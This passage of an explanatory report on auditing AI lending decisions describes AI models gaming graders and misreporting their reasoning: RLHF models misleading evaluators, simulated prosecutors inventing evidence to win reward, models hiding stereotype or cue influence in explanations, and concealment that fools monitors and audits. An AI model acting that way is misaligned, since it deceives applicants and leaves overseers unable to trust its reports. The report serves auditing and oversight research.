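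Facchini found that providers promise at most six months' notice of such changes, that some promise none, and that providers had missed their own deadlines in both cases that could be checked. But New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. Facchini recommends recording the exact version of the model with every answer and repeating the audit whenever the model changes. These records would also help in a later dispute, since an audit of this year's model is weak evidence of why last year's model refused someone.

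An organisation can also tailor its explanations to look fair, particularly if it knows how the auditor will check them. The auditor should therefore keep some test cases secret and give more weight to the decisions than to the explanations. If group B still loses 84 loans and gains 36, better-written explanations have not changed how the lender treats its applicants.

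## Training a model to give true and defensible justifications

A lender whose model fails the paired test can retrain it to give defensible explanations or faithful ones, but training for only one of these can go wrong.

In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. If the grader scores only how convincing an explanation is, training doesn't reward the model for reporting what actually changed its decision. If the grader scores only whether the model discloses what changed its decision, the model may learn to report truthfully that it refused an applicant because she belongs to group B, even though that reason is indefensible.

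### Rewarding persuasion

The best-known experiment on the first danger turned out to be flawed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly, to train a model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. Training barely improved the model's accuracy, but in one version it raised the share of wrong answers that human evaluators accepted from 41% to 65%.

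Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the earlier study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The program that graded the answers had no access to the stories, and the model usually received too little of them to work out the answer. When the researchers supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluation, and they accept that the general danger is real.

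Their result suggests that a model gains the most from being persuasive when the grader cannot check the facts. Anyone who grades a lender's explanations only by reading them is in that position, because the text does not show what the lender would have decided if the applicant's ethnic origin had been different.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, simulated trials using records from 1674 to 1913 from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. One model played a prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence, and another played a juror. The prosecutor was rewarded for raising the juror's belief in a conviction. Against a sceptical juror, the number of pieces of evidence that prosecutors invented per trial rose during training from about one to more than six, though nobody had told them to invent any. Honest tactics such as logical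 argument also tended to go with success, but the reward did not distinguish them from inventions.

Wei and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the models' use of forbidden tactics. Listing the tactics, or training the models on honest examples beforehand, helped at first, but the effect faded. Deducting points for each forbidden tactic cut their number by more than half, but the prosecutors then became only about a quarter more persuasive. Teaching the models to recognise invented evidence almost perfectly hardly reduced their use of forbidden tactics.

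An explanation can mislead a grader even if nobody designed it to. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), adding a plausible explanation to a wrong answer made 14 AI judges about 13 percentage points less likely to reject it. Explanations written to persuade were no better at misleading the judges than plain ones.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, studied a task closer to discrimination. They asked a model to choose a male or female pronoun to complete a sentence about, for example, a toolmaker, and to explain its choice. They instructed it not to rely on stereotypes about professions. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model chose the stereotypical pronoun, chose differently when "person" replaced the profession, and did not acknowledge using a stereotype.

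Before training, 13.7% of the explanations were unfaithful. Training on the preferences of an automated grader raised this to 20.8%, but training with a second, smaller grader did not cause a similar rise. Neither grader had access to what had produced an answer. In a companion task with maths problems, the larger grader gave correct answers a lower score if they mentioned using a forbidden solution than if they left this out.

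### Rewarding disclosure

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, turned the paired test into a reward. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Insert one factor into the question and ask again. The factor is either a random word or an opinion, such as a teacher's belief that the answer is A.
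3. Call the factor influential if the answer changes, and idle if it doesn't.
4. Ask the model to explain its second answer, and check whether the explanation mentions the factor.
5. Give one point if the explanation mentions an influential factor or leaves out an idle one, and nothing otherwise.
6. Repeat the explanation 16 times for each question, and adjust the model to favour the explanations that scored better than the others.

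In one illustration, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model's answer is that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If Jordan "secretly" stays late, the model's answer is that Jordan wanted to take the credit. A faithful explanation of the second answer has to mention the secrecy.

The fifth step penalises both kinds of error. If it penalised only omissions, a model could get full marks by listing every detail of an application.

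The *phi correlation* measures how closely the factors a model mentions match the factors that influenced its decisions, across many cases. It is 1 if the model mentions every influential factor and no others, and 0 if whether it mentions a factor is unrelated to that factor's influence. Suppose an auditor inserts one factor into each of 1,000 applications to our lender.

| | Mentioned | Omitted | Total |
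|---|---|---|---|
| Influential | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Idle | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

To calculate phi, we multiply the two correct cells, subtract the product of the two incorrect ones, and divide by the square root of the product of the four totals:

phi = (70 × 810 − 30 × 90) / √(100 × 900 × 160 × 840) = 54,000 / 109,982 = 0.49

The explanations are right about the factor in 880 of the 1,000 cases, which looks much better than 0.49 but is fewer than the 900 a model would get right by never mentioning any inserted factor. If the lender trained its model on these applications, the model would be rewarded more for never mentioning the factors than for honestly trying to disclose them. Cheah and colleagues avoided this by using equal numbers of influential and non-influential factors.

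Phi also depends on the mix of influential and idle factors. If the auditor had used 100 of each, and the model had still mentioned 70% of the influential factors and 10% of the idle ones, phi would have been 0.61. A lender can therefore compare its score with a published one only if both tests used a similar mix.

Cheah and colleagues trained two models with 8 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model. The table shows phi for each.

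| Model and inserted factor | Before training | After training | After training, on new datasets | After training on the other kind of factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, random words | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1, opinions | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3, random words | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3, opinions | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.07 |

Training worked well on the kinds of question the models had practised. On new datasets, only Qwen3's result on opinions held up fully. Learning to disclose one kind of factor hardly helped with the other, except that Llama 3.1 became somewhat better at disclosing random words after training on opinions. (The article's text gives the opposite direction for this transfer, but its detailed results show this one.) A lender that trains its model to disclose the influence of religion therefore can't assume that the model will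 also disclose that of a postcode.

The researchers also tried supervised training, in which a model learns from examples of correct answers. The models became better at answering yes or no when asked whether a factor had changed their answer. But when asked to explain an answer, they still tended to leave the factor out or write that it had made no difference. Similarly, the simulated prosecutors were better at recognising invented evidence than at avoiding its use.

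The researchers labeled factors as influential or not by testing the models before training, and they did not update those labels. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may have come from the models' answers changing to fit the old labels.

The check for mentions is also crude, because it looks only for the inserted word. In one example, inserting the odd word "tutorially" into a question about giving directions changed Llama's answer. The trained model earned its point for an explanation that repeated the word in passing, without saying that the word had affected the answer. A lender's model could earn the same point by noting that an applicant belongs to group B and then attributing her rejection to her debts.

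### Explanations that let a reader predict the decision

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model's written reasoning if it helps a second model predict how the first would answer in a slightly different case. Their method does not rely on matching words.

One training method adds a cue to a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one answer, and has a model answer with its reasoning. A second model reads that reasoning and predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state how the cue affected it, with up to ten attempts. Training then makes the successful version more likely and the misleading one less likely.

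To get their main score, they multiply the share of influential cues that the reader catches by the share of idle cues that the reader correctly dismisses, then take the square root. If a reader relied entirely on what our lender's 1,000 explanations mentioned, the score would be √(0.70 × 0.90), or 79%. Unlike phi, this score does not depend on how many factors of each kind the auditor inserts.

Hase and Potts trained much larger models than Cheah and colleagues did. Training raised the score of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On questions about whether one sentence implies another, the reader caught 87% of influential cues, up from 12%, and raised false alarms in fewer than 3% of cases where the cue had no influence. Instructing a model to reason faithfully helped much less than training. In a comparison of three Qwen3 models, the larger ones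 were no more open than the smallest before training, but they gained more from it.

The method barely helped with cues against an answer, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. The score for these cues rose from 53% to 57%, while the score for cues in favour of an answer rose from 34% to 72%. If the same is true of loan decisions, a model might disclose what helped an applicant but leave out what counted against her, which she needs to know to challenge a refusal.

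The reader's accuracy also improved only slightly, by about two points, when the second case was a related question instead of the same question without the cue.

Hase and Potts deliberately take no view on whether a cue is a good reason, so their experiment also illustrates the second danger. In one case, a user asked whether it was morally unacceptable to eat a doughnut that her husband had been saving, and said she thought it wasn't. Before training, the model noted her opinion and agreed with her, without acknowledging that the opinion had affected its answer. After training, it wrote that it would normally say yes but would adjust its answer to match her view, and then agreed with her.

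A lender's model trained in this way might correctly conclude that an applicant can repay, write that it will refuse her because she belongs to group B, and refuse her. That admission would be very useful to an auditor, but the refusal would still be unlawful.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained a copy of a model to explain the decisions of the original, which they left unchanged. They added a hint, such as "Hint: B", to multiple-choice questions, recorded how the original's answers changed without it, and trained the copy to predict those changes. When the original was Qwen3-8B, its trained copy predicted the result exactly in 83.4% of cases. A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, did so in 58.1% of cases after the same training, and untrained Qwen3-8B in only 8.9%.

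The copy's advantage over the outsider fits Mayne and colleagues' finding that models have some information about their own decisions that others lack. A lender could use this arrangement to improve its explanations without changing any decisions, so an earlier audit of them would still be valid. Li and colleagues warn that such explanations must still be checked by experiment when the stakes are high.

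### Changing the decision

If a faithful explanation reveals an unlawful reason, the lender has to change the decision. The easiest method is to tell the model not to discriminate, but *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) shows how unreliable such instructions can be.

Researchers asked models to choose job applicants for interview and tried four different warnings against bias. The warnings worked in simple tests, where the gaps between groups were close to zero. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from about 2 points to 11. The models' explanations never mentioned race or gender,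 even in 63 cases where changing one of them had reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the models internally. As a model reads a text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. The researchers averaged these lists over texts about White people and over texts about Black people. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that tracks race, and they found a direction for gender in the same way. While the model reads an application, the edit moves its activations to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction:

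v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is a list of activations, u is the direction (with length 1), v·u is how far v lies along u, and b is the midpoint. If texts about women average 3 along the direction and texts about men average 1, the midpoint is 2. Every application then moves to 2 along the direction, including one that measured 2.8. The rest of each list stays the same.

The edit reduced the gaps to less than one point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all cases. It also worked when a résumé gave no name and signalled race only through a college, such as Morehouse, where most students are Black. This is encouraging because the researchers had found the directions using other texts, which stated race or signalled it by name. On a general knowledge test, two models' scores fell by less than half a point, but Gemma-3 12B's fell by 3.7 points.

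The edit requires access to a model's internal calculations, so Karvonen and Marks could test it only on models whose parameters are public. Those models are now old, and the tests compared only Black candidates with White candidates and men with women. A gap of up to 2.5 points can remain after the edit, which may matter to a large lender, since the gap in our worked audit was only 2.4 points.

The edit can make an ordinary explanation more faithful. If it stops ethnic origin from affecting the decision, an explanation that cites only debts no longer omits that influence. But the edit does not justify a neutral rule that disadvantages one group. Our lender's university variable would still disadvantage group B even if the model had no information about anyone's ethnic origin.

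Li and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to train a model's behaviour to match its explanations. If a model's explanations wrongly state that it refuses loans only to people whose debts exceed 40% of their income, the lender could train it to follow that rule. This would help only if the rule was lawful.

### Teaching a model what counts as a good reason

Faithfulness training does not teach a model which reasons are good enough. The design below for training defensibility is a proposal, but it borrows from tested methods, such as the penalties Wei and colleagues used.

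The lender should set its criteria before the model sees any cases. For a single refusal, the grader can then check whether each stated reason is one of those criteria and whether the facts support it. A short program can calculate whether an applicant's debts exceed 40% of her income, and fluent writing won't affect the result.

The four legal stages apply to the rule rather than to the letter sent to one applicant, which cannot prove that a debt limit is necessary. But the lender could train a model to draft the case for a rule, grading each draft by the evidence it contains.

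| Stage | Evidence that earns the point | Statement that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Figures showing the losses that the rule is meant to prevent | "We value responsible lending" |
| Suitability | Repayment data for this particular rule | The accuracy of the whole model |
| Necessity | Results for other rules with a smaller disparity | A comparison with choosing borrowers at random |
| Balance | The number of good payers refused and the harm to them | "We consider the rule proportionate" |

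The grader should require the draft to pass every stage, just as the rule must. If the grader added up points instead, a draft that tested no alternatives could make up for it with a long section on the aim. The grader also needs the underlying data. Otherwise, the model could be rewarded for inventing figures, as the simulated prosecutors invented evidence.

The balance stage is the hardest to grade. A program can check how many good payers were refused, but a person has to judge whether the harm is excessive. Lawyers grading the same draft may disagree, and it would be better to record their disagreement than to train the model on a single score that hides it.

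Decided cases could serve as examples, provided they include failed defences. In the electricity meter case, the company said tampering was common knowledge but supplied no proof. But a model may already have read about famous cases and could repeat the outcome without having learned the principle. The lender can reduce this problem by altering the facts. The company's argument on the aim should score higher if it produces detailed records of tampering in that district, but the score should stay the same if the new version only describes the same lack of evidence more elegantly.

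Court decisions are an unrepresentative sample of disputes, because many disputes settle or never reach a judge. They also apply local law, so a model trained on both British and American cases would have to learn that an argument can succeed in one country and fail in the other.

The model also needs to be able to answer that no justification exists. Otherwise it has to produce the best excuse it can find for every rule, including rules that nobody should defend. The training cases should include a fair number with no good defence, but if nearly all of them were like that, the model could score well by always answering that no justification exists. When the model gives this answer in use, the rule or the refusal should go to a person with the power to change it.

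### Combining the two rewards

Suppose the lender gives each explanation one point for being faithful and one for being defensible. The obvious ways of combining the points do not work.

| What the model does | Faithful | Defensible | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses because of debts, and cites them | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Refuses because of ethnic origin, and admits it | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
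| Refuses because of ethnic origin, and cites debts | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With either method, an admission scores the same as a cover story, so training does not favour honesty. An admission should score more than a cover story but less than a lawful decision with a true explanation. The lender could, for example, score them 0.5, 0 and 1 respectively.

Even then, a cover story that the grader doesn't detect scores 1. If the grader tests for the influence of ethnic origin in only one case in ten, cover stories earn 0.9 on average, and admissions still earn 0.5. The lender would have to deduct more than four points for each detected cover story to make concealment the worse choice:

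0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5

During training, the lender can test every case for the factors it suspects. But if nobody thinks to test a factor, the grader won't detect its influence, so no penalty will help.

Ferreira and colleagues tested something close to a combined reward. Whenever replacing the profession changed the model's answer, they added a sentence to the response admitting that the model had used stereotypes. The grader scored the response with that sentence included, so the model could no longer protect its score by hiding the stereotype. Training on these scores reduced unfaithful explanations to 10.7%, compared with 20.8% under the ordinary reward. The same method did not help in the maths task, and a version that also used the correct answers helped only a little.

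The researchers added the admission even when the model had already made one. Their method therefore mainly discourages a model from using stereotypes and does little to reward it for admitting that it used them. This may be the right priority for a lender, because applicants benefit more from a lawful decision than from an accurate explanation of an unlawful one.

The lender could also apply the two rewards separately, one to the decision and one to the explanation. The decision would earn points for following the criteria and for staying the same when only the applicant's group changes. The explanation would earn points only for being true, so the model would lose no points for admitting a fault in the decision. Ferreira and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models learned to fabricate reasoning that misled a monitor used during training, which is a reason to avoid penalising an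 explanation for what it admits. This is also a proposal, and the separation may be incomplete if one model produces both outputs, because training one can affect the other.

Either design also needs a check on the quality of the decisions, because a model could make its decisions easy to explain by refusing everyone who has any debt. Cheah and colleagues suggest adding a reward for task performance, but warn that more objectives could make training less stable and easier to game.

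### Keeping some tests back

If a lender trains its model on paired applications and then audits it with similar pairs, the lender can no longer treat a good result as evidence of how the model handles other traits, or even the same trait expressed in another way, because the training may have changed only how the model responds to pairs like these. The training still benefits applicants if the model really stops reacting to sentences about religion.

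The experiments suggest that held-back tests should differ from the training examples in more than wording. Hase and Potts trained models on six cues and tested them on six others. With rewritten reasoning, the score on the unfamiliar cues reached 81%, so the models had learned more than the wording of the practice cues. But the unfamiliar cues still pointed towards an answer, and the method did poorly with cues that pointed away from one. An audit that used only rephrased training examples could miss such a failure.

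Our lender could divide its tests like this:

| Purpose | Tests |
|---|---|
| Training | Sentences that state an applicant's religion or ethnic origin |
| Choosing between trained versions | The same traits in new wording, and names that suggest them |
| Final audit | Languages, hobbies and colleges that suggest a group, and details that count against an applicant |

An outside auditor should write the final tests and keep them secret. The auditor should also use a different grader from the training one, because the model may have learned the training grader's weaknesses. Ferreira and colleagues did this by detecting admissions with a separate model that they used only for evaluation.

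The auditor has to measure influence again after training, as after any change to a model, because explanations that were accurate about the old model may be wrong about the new one.

A secret test also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because a lender that submits twenty versions of its model and keeps the best is partly selecting for luck, as in the search for alternatives. The auditor should therefore limit the number of attempts and report how many there were. If the lender asks for the failed cases to train on, the auditor can hand them over but will need new cases for the next audit.
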